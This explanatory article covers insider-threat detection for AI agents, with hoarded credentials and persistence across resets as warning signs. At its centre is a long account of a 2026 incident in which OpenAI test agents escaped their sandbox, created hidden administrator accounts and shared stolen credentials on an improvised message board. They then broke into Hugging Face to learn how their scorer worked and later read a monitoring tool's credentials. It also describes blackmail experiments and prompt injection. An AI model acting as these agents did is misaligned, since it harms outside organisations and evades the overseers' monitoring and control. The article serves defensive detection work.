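# Insider-threat detection for AI agents: hoarded data and credentials, and persistence across resets, as warning signs

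## What insider-threat detection is and why it is applied to AI agents

Insider-threat detection means watching people who have legitimate access to an organisation's systems for signs that they are misusing it. These insiders are harder to catch than outside hackers, who have to break in and tend to leave traces when they do. An employee who copies a customer database may use the same password, laptop and menu command as on any other day. Investigators therefore look at how much insiders copy, which systems they open, and what they leave behind when they go.

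Security teams and AI companies now apply the same practice to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as a shell (a text window for typing commands to a computer), a browser or company software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) distinguishes ordinary generative AI, which produces text or images for a person to use, from agents, which plan and take actions in other software without needing a person to step in. The organisation grants an agent the access it needs to take these actions.

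Two warning signs used to detect human insider threats are also important for AI agents. A warning sign is an observable event that makes misuse more likely without proving it. The first sign is accumulation, which means gathering more data or credentials than the task needs, at once or little by little. A credential is anything that grants access, such as a password, token, key or certificate. The second is persistence, which means that files, accounts, access or instructions survive a reset. A reset returns an agent's environment or memory to a known clean state. Both signs can have innocent explanations, so a security team has to decide when to stop the agent before investigating.

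### Access or intent

The term "insider threat" is less accusatory in most official definitions than in everyday speech. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as any person who "has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that this person will do harm with that access, "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition covers both a spy and a clerk who mistypes an email address and sends a confidential document to a competitor.

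Older definitions were narrower. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insider incidents since 2001, at first with the US Secret Service. Slides from that joint study defined insiders as current or former employees or contractors who "intentionally exceeded or misused" their authorised access (Carnegie Mellon University, 2006). By 2021 the programme had collected more than 3,000 incidents and dropped the requirement of intentional misuse. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defined an insider as an individual with present or past authorised access to critical assets, who might do harm "either maliciously or unintentionally".

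Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) made the same change in May 2023 and published its reasons. Until then, it had used "insider" only for a person who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. Its research had since indicated that people who mean no harm can also cause direct losses. The old definition also did not separate everyone who has access from the few who become a threat, as security teams need to do.

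The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives two definitions of *insider* in its glossary. One is "an entity inside the security perimeter" that has authorisation to use a system and uses it in a way its authorisers did not approve. Under this definition, access alone does not make an entity an insider, and intent is irrelevant. The other definition covers any person with authorised access. NIST's entry for *insider threat* includes harm done unwittingly.

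The shift from intent to access makes it easier to apply the concept to agents, because nobody has to settle what an AI model intends before watching what it does. However, most of these definitions still refer to people. NIST's "entity" could cover a piece of software, but CISA and NPSA write of persons, and Gardner and colleagues define a workforce member as "a human person". CISA did not widen the category when it revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA updates insider threat guide*, the new material on AI deals with the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

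The idea of treating AI agents as insiders has come mainly from practitioners. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management firm SailPoint, argues that the category now includes AI agents alongside contractors and vendors. Many of his peers seem to agree. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 chief information security officers by Trellix, a firm that sells security software. These practitioners use "insider" to mean anyone or anything with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, whatever its intent.

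### The malicious, the negligent and the compromised insider

Practitioners commonly sort insider incidents by whether the harm came from malice, carelessness, or an outsider who had taken control of a trusted account or person. CISA's list separates negligence from accident and adds collusion and third parties such as vendors, but it has no category for compromised insiders. CISA classifies an employee opening an infected attachment as an accident.

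A malicious human insider acts for personal gain or out of a grievance. The equivalent among AI agents is a misaligned model, whose training has given it goals its developers did not intend. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this an "agentic insider threat" and stresses that it involves no outside attacker. The misbehaviour may develop gradually or appear only when something triggers it. The survey concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is because it defines the agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. A real misaligned model might well slip up in testing. If it does pass, the only remaining evidence is how it behaves in use.

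Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of June 2025 made the idea widely known. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, then threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Models from every developer blackmailed people or leaked documents in at least some scenarios, although Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

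Negligent people ignore security policies or lose memory sticks, while negligent agents misread instructions or act with too much zeal. Among agents, negligence seems to be more common than malice. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (Kahn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor that the company used to analyse roughly a million tasks by coding agents. Most of the events it flagged involved no adversarial intent and came more often from "agent misinterpretation or overeagerness to achieve a user's goal". This finding covers only one company's coding agents and the events the monitor caught, so a capable saboteur that hid its work would not be counted.

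Overeagerness often takes the form of perseverance, an agent's refusal to give up on a task. (Some writers call this persistence, a term also used for files or access that survive a reset.) Rob Schuett, who works for the insider-risk vendor DTEX, describes a test of it in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*. Schuett's team told an agent to find sensitive files on a company computer and send them to a phone through the messaging service Telegram. The agent found the files, packed them into an archive and split it to get under Telegram's size limit. In another run Telegram failed, so the agent uploaded the data to a public file-sharing site and sent back a link. The test suggests that an agent may find a second route when the first one fails, without being asked to. It is poor evidence that agents steal on their own initiative, because a human ordered the theft.

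A compromised human insider is someone whose account an attacker has taken over, or whom an attacker has coerced or fooled. Attackers usually compromise agents through prompt injection. They hide instructions in text the agent will read, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware after reading a phishing email that contains a malicious prompt. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has access and receives both its instructions and its mail as text.

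Real incidents may mix these types. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares NPSA's guidance on human insiders with the risk analysis in a research exercise about a company called RobotCorp. The analysis treated sabotage by a scheming AI (one that pursues its own goals while hiding them) as a central danger, which NPSA's guidance supports. But the analysis left out two risks that anyone used to human collusion would have looked for: an AI that influences employees for the worse, and an AI that opens company systems for a malicious outsider.

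The class of insider threat is usually unknown at the moment of detection. Booth writes in SecureWorld that when the credentials are legitimate, it is "incredibly difficult to decipher" whether an action results from malice, a mistake or a compromised account, so detection has to start with the action and leave the cause for later.

### Where the two warning signs come from

Harold Martin, a contractor for the US National Security Agency and other agencies, took classified material home for about two decades. When FBI agents searched his Maryland property in August 2016, they found documents in his house and car, and prosecutors estimated that the agents seized about 50 terabytes of digital material. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to wilfully retaining national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors never showed that anyone else had received any of the material,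 and the defence described him as a compulsive hoarder.

The case is instructive because it differs from the usual picture of a leak. A monitor that looked only for secrets being sent to a foreign government or a newspaper might have found nothing. In principle, a monitor could have detected that Martin took more than his work required, but the excess grew slowly, so his activity might not have looked unusual on any single day.

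Persistence was already a problem among system administrators, who create other people's accounts and can therefore create spare ones. In September 2016 the bootmaker Lucchese, in El Paso, Texas, dismissed an IT worker named Joe Venzor. Soon afterwards the company's email and application servers went down, and someone had deleted files needed to restart them. Investigators traced the attack to an administrator account whose name made it look like an office printer's. Venzor pleaded guilty the following year.

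Closing Venzor's personal login would not have affected that account. An early edition of the CERT guide from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already listed "deactivate computer access following termination" among its sixteen practices, but that advice works only for access the employer knows about.

The same gap appears with agents, but over a shorter period. A run is one agent's work on one task. Organisations often give each run a fresh virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer that software can quickly create and delete, and they reset the environment between runs or after an incident. The reset should remove whatever the last run made inside the machine. But if the agent created an access key at a cloud provider, deleting the machine doesn't remove the key, because the key exists outside the machine, much as the printer account existed outside Venzor's own login.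 An instruction that the agent wrote into a memory shared between runs may also survive. Useful notes that the developers wanted the agent to keep may survive too, so survival alone is weak evidence of a threat.

The idea of accumulation also has to be adapted to AI agents. Suppose an agent is assigned to fix a fault in a billing program and needs one database password to do it. If the agent also opens files that hold the passwords of six other systems, it has gone beyond the task, though perhaps only because it was looking for the reason a login failed. To judge how unusual this is, a security team needs a baseline, a description of the agent's normal behaviour to compare with its later behaviour. Software vendors sell tools for this as behavioural analytics. The team also needs to know the detector's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags. At a rate of 1 per cent, an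 organisation with 10,000 harmless runs a day would face 100 false alarms a day.

Some signs leave less room for innocent explanations, such as the use of a decoy credential. Defenders plant these fake credentials, which have no legitimate use, so that any use of one raises an alarm. When an alarm seems serious enough, defenders contain the agent, stopping it from acting further while keeping the evidence of what it did. Deleting the agent's virtual machine would stop the agent but would not keep the evidence.

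### What carries over from people to agents

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) write that there has been no meaningful exchange between AI research and personnel security, the field that deals with trusted staff who become a risk. They argue that some of the concepts that help with human insiders also apply to "AI insiders". The 22 practices that Gardner and colleagues recommend suggest which ones. Several concern systems and carry over with little change: setting a baseline, controlling software changes, dividing sensitive duties, and limiting the ways data can leave. Others concern people, such as interviewing job candidates and reducing workplace stress, and have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

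The loss is larger than it may look, because human programmes combine technical observations, such as access logs, with information from colleagues, managers and personnel files. This second kind of evidence may reveal debts, a quarrel or a missed promotion before anything shows up on a computer. It is mostly unavailable for an agent, though test results for the same model and records of its earlier runs are a partial substitute. Working hours are also of little use to an investigator, because an agent may run at any hour, whereas an accountant's login at three in the morning is worth a question.

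The comparison between AI agents and human insiders is harder to make for motive. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls a scheming AI only "somewhat analogous" to a human insider, and notes that if an agent has no motivation, the risks that depend on scheming may not materialise. Accidents and prompt injection would remain risks, since neither requires the agent to have a motive. Deterrence may not work on AI agents either, because it relies on people's fear of being caught and punished, and it is unclear whether AI models have anything comparable.

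Job roles are also an unreliable guide to what an agent should access. Companies usually grant access by role, so a systems administrator has privileges that a receptionist lacks. John Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that this breaks down for agents because it can become unclear whom an agent is working for, and one agent may do work that belongs to several roles. Access that is proper in one task may be improper minutes later in another. An agent's role, if it has one, may also be so broad that nothing falls outside it, which is a good reason to judge the data and credentials an agent accumulates against its task instead.

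In return, defenders gain abilities they never had with people. An agent acts through software tools, so its operator can record each command and result, while no log captures what an employee read on a colleague's desk. The operator can also replay an episode by restoring the saved environment and giving the agent the same task again, perhaps with a suspicious email removed. Because a model's output varies between attempts, one replay is weak evidence, but several may show whether the email made the difference. The operator can also pause an agent at will. This interrupts some work, which can cause problems, but it avoids the risks of suspending an employee on a weak suspicion, which can ruin a career and lead to a lawsuit. Operators can therefore reasonably act on thinner evidence with agents than with employees.

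The logs don't always show who acted or why. In Schuett's test, the agent used the employee's credentials, so every signal looked normal, and such a log attributes the agent's actions to the employee. *Agentic AI safety guidance*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that agentic systems can also obscure what caused an action. Even with a complete list of commands, an investigator may not know whether the model misread its task or followed an instruction buried in a web page.

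Defenders may have less time to stop an AI agent than a human insider. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, borrows openly from insider-threat prevention. But he told Kahn that AI is "systematically different from humans"; agents might act far faster than a rogue employee, and at greater scale. In the Trellix survey that Pogorelec reports, detection and response took 15 hours on average. An agent issuing one command every ten seconds would issue 5,400 in that time.

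A company may run hundreds of copies of one model at once. These copies share whatever flaws the model has, whereas employees differ enough that one clerk's dishonesty is little evidence about the next. The same poisoned document could therefore cause many copies to misbehave together. Insider-threat programmes for humans commonly compare each person with peers in the same job, but this method is weaker for identical copies because none stands out if they all go wrong in the same way. However, what investigators learn from one copy probably helps them understand the rest.

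### The dispute over the label

Some security writers think the comparison to insiders misplaces the problem. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. A stronger version of this argument treats an agent as software with excess permissions. If the agent read the payroll database, someone had let it, and the remedy is to withdraw the permission. On this view, talk of insiders distracts from the dull but effective job of enforcing least privilege, the rule that each user gets only the access its work requires. The insider label also suits firms that sell monitoring, and several of its most vocal proponents work for such firms.

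Limiting access helps, because an agent cannot hoard credentials it cannot reach. Even Schuett, who wants companies to treat every agent as an insider, writes in SecurityInfoWatch that tight limits on access and on what an agent can run would shut down most of what today's agents rely on.

But limiting permissions is not enough, because insiders need some access to do their work. Martin held a security clearance, and a system administrator must be able to create accounts. Flynn's point about tasks also implies that a fixed set of permissions wide enough for all of an agent's tasks will be too wide for most of them. Permissions can also fail, as they did in 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their environment and into the production systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) calls for both strict privilege controls and continuous monitoring,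 along with human oversight.

Both camps want narrower permissions, so much of their disagreement is about the word "insider". The critics are right that the word can imply a motive, and the Google DeepMind figures suggest that a team that presumed malice would usually be wrong. That objection is much weaker if "insider" refers only to access, as in CISA's definition. In practice, the camps still disagree about how much misuse remains once the permissions are right. An agent with proper access to a customer database can look up one record or copy all of them, and a team needs a log of the agent's actions to tell which it did.

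## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, without instructions from any person, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in a shared system since May and had begun to use other people's credentials. Some OpenAI staff saw part of this at the time and let the work continue.

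Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a second account, mainly of July 7 to 13. They wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research.

### The test and the package service

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task the agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it tested them without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. As a precaution, it ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual machine with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents.

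The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, JFrog's package service (a store of ready-made software components), which OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory itself could reach the internet, and many runs used the same credential to access it. It was outside the sandboxes, so whatever an agent wrote there remained after the run ended.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the specified flaw is no use in 30 to 40 per cent of them, according to Wijk and colleagues, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents rarely gave up, which explains much of what followed. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

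### May: notes between agents

OpenAI dates the first stray file an agent left in Artifactory to April 20 in its table of events, but to May 8 in its main text. In the May 8 case, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through Artifactory, failed, and left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent, whose task depended on a missing protein data file, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

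On May 13 other agents found such notes and began to write their own. The notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared credential already allowed agents to write files, so they did not need to hack anything. They were acting as insiders, because OpenAI had given them this access but had not approved this use of it. The same day, an agent with permission to browse the internet looked for the missing file on Hugging Face, using a stranger's credential that was already exposed online.

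The May 8 file was weak evidence because the agent left it by accident. A note addressed to other agents was stronger evidence, since OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone. But OpenAI does not mention anyone seeing the notes in mid-May, or any response to them.

By May 26, partly with the help of information on the board, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access. In an unrelated workload that day, agents collected six exposed Hugging Face credentials. They used these to create a repository and set up a small application on Hugging Face that relayed their web requests. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in, which came more than six weeks later, but in both cases agents gathered strangers' credentials to look for a file.

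Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's wording supports only the claim that this one team knew, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. OpenAI does not name the team or say how it responded, and the training and testing continued.

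### June 26 and 27: administrator accounts and an alert

On June 11, OpenAI began training a new experimental model that it described as "highly persistent", according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk. The model had access to Artifactory, and so to the messages that earlier agents had left there.

On the evening of June 26 (all times are UTC), agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw in Artifactory and obtained administrator rights. Within about twenty minutes they had created two administrator accounts, at 20:28 and 20:37. Later that night they began installing plug-ins, small add-on programs that eventually let them run their own commands inside the service.

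Like the account that Joe Venzor left behind at Lucchese, these administrator accounts stayed open to anyone who knew of them, including later agents. They were also hard to explain innocently. A stray file may just be left over from a task, but an agent that installs software packages has no reason to create an administrator account. OpenAI records no alert about the accounts at the time, and responders found evidence of them only on July 5.

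A monitoring tool did raise an alert on June 27, but for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections in turn to learn which ones are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

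OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. They may have taken the port sweep for expected behavior in a hacking test. That would be reasonable for the sweep alone, but it doesn't explain the message board, which was not part of the test. The responders knew more on June 27 than anyone had in May, and the new administrator accounts were at most about a day old. Checking Artifactory's list of administrators would probably have revealed them. Instead, the agents kept their access for another eight days and used the board to share commands, results and credentials.

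### July 4 to 7: outage, rebuild and restart

The agents exposed their activity by sending so much traffic to Artifactory that it became unavailable late on July 4. A monitoring alert on July 5 led responders to investigate. This time they found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, the plug-ins and changed settings, and concluded that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took the service offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

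A rebuilt Artifactory came online early on July 6. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and it reported the flaw to JFrog. As a response to broken software, this was quick and fairly thorough.

The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant, although on-call staff had identified it on June 27 and another team had seen it in May. They fixed the flaw that agents had used, without asking why agents that were supposed to be isolated had been helping one another for weeks. OpenAI seems to have kept this focus on security for some time. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the Hugging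 Face break-in as mainly a security issue, and only later as a result of the models' own misaligned strategies.

The reset removed the accounts, the plug-ins, the messages and the old credential, but left in place the impossible tasks, a package service that many agents shared, and the models themselves. On the afternoon of July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed. OpenAI does not say whether agents or its own staff made them.

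OpenAI approved a restart on July 7. Researchers launched ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of which ran for days. The earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00. Just after midnight that night, agents again reached a page on the public internet.

### July 8 to 10: the board returns

The message board was back within a day of the restart. One agent had spent hours on a task before concluding that the specified flaw could not produce the flag. It had noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents would see the folders' names. At about 23:00 on July 8, it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

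OpenAI dates the board's return to 16:01, seven hours before that first request. The two accounts may not conflict, because OpenAI may be counting an early test. Wijk and colleagues write that the same agent discovered the trick with folders about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. They also found a smaller board in another part of Artifactory that was active about five hours before the main one.

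None of the old board's messages survived the reset, and the agent that founded the new board did not even know about the smaller one already running. But OpenAI points out that the agents were using a model it had trained while the earlier board and the unapproved internet access existed. Its later review found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs behind that model. The habit may therefore have persisted in the model, which rebuilding Artifactory would not change. It is also possible that any capable agent with an impossible task and a shared place to write would have had the same idea. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the practical result was the same for the people who approved the restart.

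On the morning of July 9, the founding agent found a dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful but required its owner's permission. It asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. At 09:41 on July 10, another agent found some in a public dataset and immediately posted them. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, all with permission to write to Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues mention only two working ones. The difference hardly matters for detection, because agents working on an ExploitGym task should not have had any.

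Sharing the fourteen credentials on the board made this accumulation worse because it made them available to hundreds of agents, including agents in later runs that had never searched for a credential. If the credentials had stayed in one sandbox, they would have been usable for only one run. A detector that examined each agent separately would have recorded one unusual search and many agents reading folder names.

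By then the agents also had systems outside OpenAI to work from. On July 9 they took control of a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and began storing data in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had also obtained Artifactory access tokens that were valid for a year.

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed any of this as it happened. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

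### July 11 to 13: the intrusion

Early on July 11, agents got a Hugging Face server to return production credentials, which were on the message board by 05:04. At 16:07, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control of several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

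Altogether they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They gathered credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, code storage, cloud accounts and private network, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. They also copied a private 731-megabyte file belonging to CyberGym, a hacking test similar to ExploitGym. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content they reached was limited to five datasets, all apparently connected with the challenges and solutions of the two tests.

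Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and 13 and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the attacker took between July 9 and 13, mostly commands, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists 7,677 actions on July 11 but only 1,135 on July 10. That was the day before the break-in and one of the quietest, so watching for a jump in volume would have given Hugging Face little advance warning.

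Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Others refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and another that declined on the board. OpenAI describes no case in which a refusal reached staff.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found a slightly different motive. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the board. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

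The incident doesn't fit neatly into the usual division between malicious, negligent and compromised insiders. The agents were trying to complete an assigned task, which looks like overeagerness, yet many recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside that task. Some also acted on what other agents told them, much as a compromised agent acts on what an attacker tells it. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

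At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to contain, so the runs were not ended as a decision to contain the agents. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### How each company noticed

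Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits the detection of the break-in to an automated system in which a language model sorts through security signals. The system connected several signals, none of which revealed the agents on its own.

Later accounts agree that there was evidence of the attack before anyone acted on it, but disagree about which step failed. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's fuller timeline of July 27, several security layers produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them in time or raised the alert level as it should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says instead that the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The security training organisation SANS adds that the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation. The intrusion ran over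 a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took longer to detect its agents' activity. On July 17, having read about the break-in, it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. By then, its agents had spent several more days attacking OpenAI's internal systems. At 12:03 on July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity and permission calls inside OpenAI that involved Artifactory's roles. The alert came eleven days after agents had regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. On the same day, agents using a different model became Artifactory administrators again with key material that earlier agents had left behind.

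Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Nobody had yet connected any of this with Hugging Face. On July 20, as the clean-up began, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had used them, and this was how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own agents.

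### Whether an earlier response would have helped

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a shorter account published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* treats "could" as a serious retreat. The events support "should", at least for June 27, when responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving into the network.

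Stopping that run in June would have prevented the July break-in only if OpenAI had also found the accounts, understood the board and kept similar tests offline until it had dealt with both. OpenAI did shut the agents out of Artifactory on July 5, for a better-documented reason, but they were back on the internet within hours of the restart.

Knowing how the incident ended may also lead people to judge the early signs too harshly. OpenAI has not published how often agents leave stray files or notes that lead to nothing, and without that figure nobody can estimate how many false alarms a stricter rule would have caused in May. The incident was not entirely isolated, however. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

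Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees, whom the newspaper did not name, said that no extra security followed. If their account is right, executives knew about the gap in monitoring before the incident.

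OpenAI states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running in July, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is a best case, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour while investigating the incident, and the next group of agents may behave differently. OpenAI also has not published a false-alarm rate alongside the claim.

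An alert also has to change what responders do. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, an alert reached the on-call staff, and they understood much of what it meant. OpenAI has since told responders to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

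## Recording what agents do and setting a baseline

To act on an alert like the one on June 27, responders have to work out which run did what, whether it had permission, and what it left behind. They can do this only if someone decided beforehand what to log.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose that this time the agent assigned to fix a fault in a billing program opens a file of payroll passwords, logs in with one of them, and saves a script on a server that other agents also use. To understand this later, an investigator needs some records from before the agent's first action. The software that launches the run should give it a unique identity and record the person or process that started it. If another agent started the run, the log should also include that agent's run identity, so that the investigator can trace the chain back to a human. The launcher should also record the access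 it granted, in this case to the billing code and one database. Without that record, the investigator can see that the agent opened a payroll file but not whether anyone had allowed it to.

Once the agent is working, the log should record each tool call, with its input, result and time, and each credential the agent uses, with the system that accepted it. Logging a fingerprint of the credential (a short code computed from it) is safer than logging the credential itself, because a log full of working passwords would be worth stealing. Comparing the credentials the agent used with those it received then reveals accumulation, such as a payroll password that it used but was never given.

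The most important log entries for detecting persistence are writes to anything that outlasts the run, such as a shared server, a package store, a cloud account or a memory that later agents read. If a billing agent leaves a script in one of these places, the security team may never learn that it exists unless the log records both the script and the run that wrote it.

Few logging systems record all of this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 designs for logging what agents do. The designs commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but the survey describes only three that record permissions. Software can observe an action directly, but someone has to attach the relevant permission to it. A company may therefore have a detailed log and still be unable to tell whether an agent exceeded its access.

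### Shared credentials and the place for logs

If a service can identify agents only by a shared credential, like the one many OpenAI runs used, it attributes all their activity to a single user. When one of 500 agents sharing a key uploads a file, an investigator can try to match the time of the upload to one agent's activity, but this fails when hundreds of agents are active in the same minute. Sharing a key also makes any baseline unreliable. If each of the 500 agents downloads ten packages, the service records 5,000 downloads by one user, and an agent that downloads 40 extra raises the total by less than 1 per cent. The team also can't cut off that agent at the service without revoking the key for the other 499.

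Maloof and Stephens (2007), in *elicit*, faced a similar problem with people. They recorded more than 91 million events on a company's internal network, and 83 per cent of these had no user attached at first. They inferred the user for about two thirds of the unattributed events by checking who had been active on the same computer shortly before and after. On a sample of 100 events, their results matched those of two network engineers 99 times. But the method relied on one person using one computer for hours. Most of the events they could not attribute came from 25 machines running automated processes, which are the closest thing in their study to agents.

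Wang and colleagues found that most designs log from inside the software that runs the agent. This captures useful context, such as the plan the agent was following when it made a call. But an agent with a shell on the same machine may be able to edit or delete the log, perhaps only to clear disk space. The log may also record just one tool call, "run this script", when the script opens a thousand files.

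Other designs monitor the agent from outside. *TraceAegis* (2025) collects tool calls at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, and needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. AgentSight, one of the tools that Wang and colleagues describe, monitors the agent from the core of the operating system, so it can record what a script does after the agent starts it. But a gateway records a request for a file without the instruction that led to it. A team therefore needs logs from both inside and outside the agent, joined by the run's identity, but the survey found only a few designs that combine them.

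All log entries, whatever their source, should go to a separate store that no agent can alter and whose credentials no agent holds. This precaution is reasonable because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool.

### Guidance from NIST and RAND

NIST is working on agent identity but has not yet set rules for it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project would apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. It would look for ways to distinguish agents from humans, link each agent to the user who delegated work to it, and tie each logged action to the agent that took it. It would also track where an agent's data and instructions came from, which would help investigators who suspect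 prompt injection.

One of the standards under consideration, SPIFFE, lets an organisation issue a cryptographic identity to each piece of running software. If a company issued a new identity for every agent run, a shared service could log which run had called it. Another standard, SCIM, automates creating and removing accounts, which could help a team close an agent's accounts on many systems at once.

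Much of the paper consists of questions to industry, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to grant the least necessary access to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. For detecting either warning sign, an identity for each run seems the better choice, provided that the log also names the model and the agent's role so that a team can still group similar runs. Another question is how to ensure that agents log their actions in a tamper-proof way. If this means that agents should write their own logs, the design is weak, because tamper-proof storage doesn't prevent an agent from writing a false entry. The gateway and the services that the agent calls are more reliable sources for the log.

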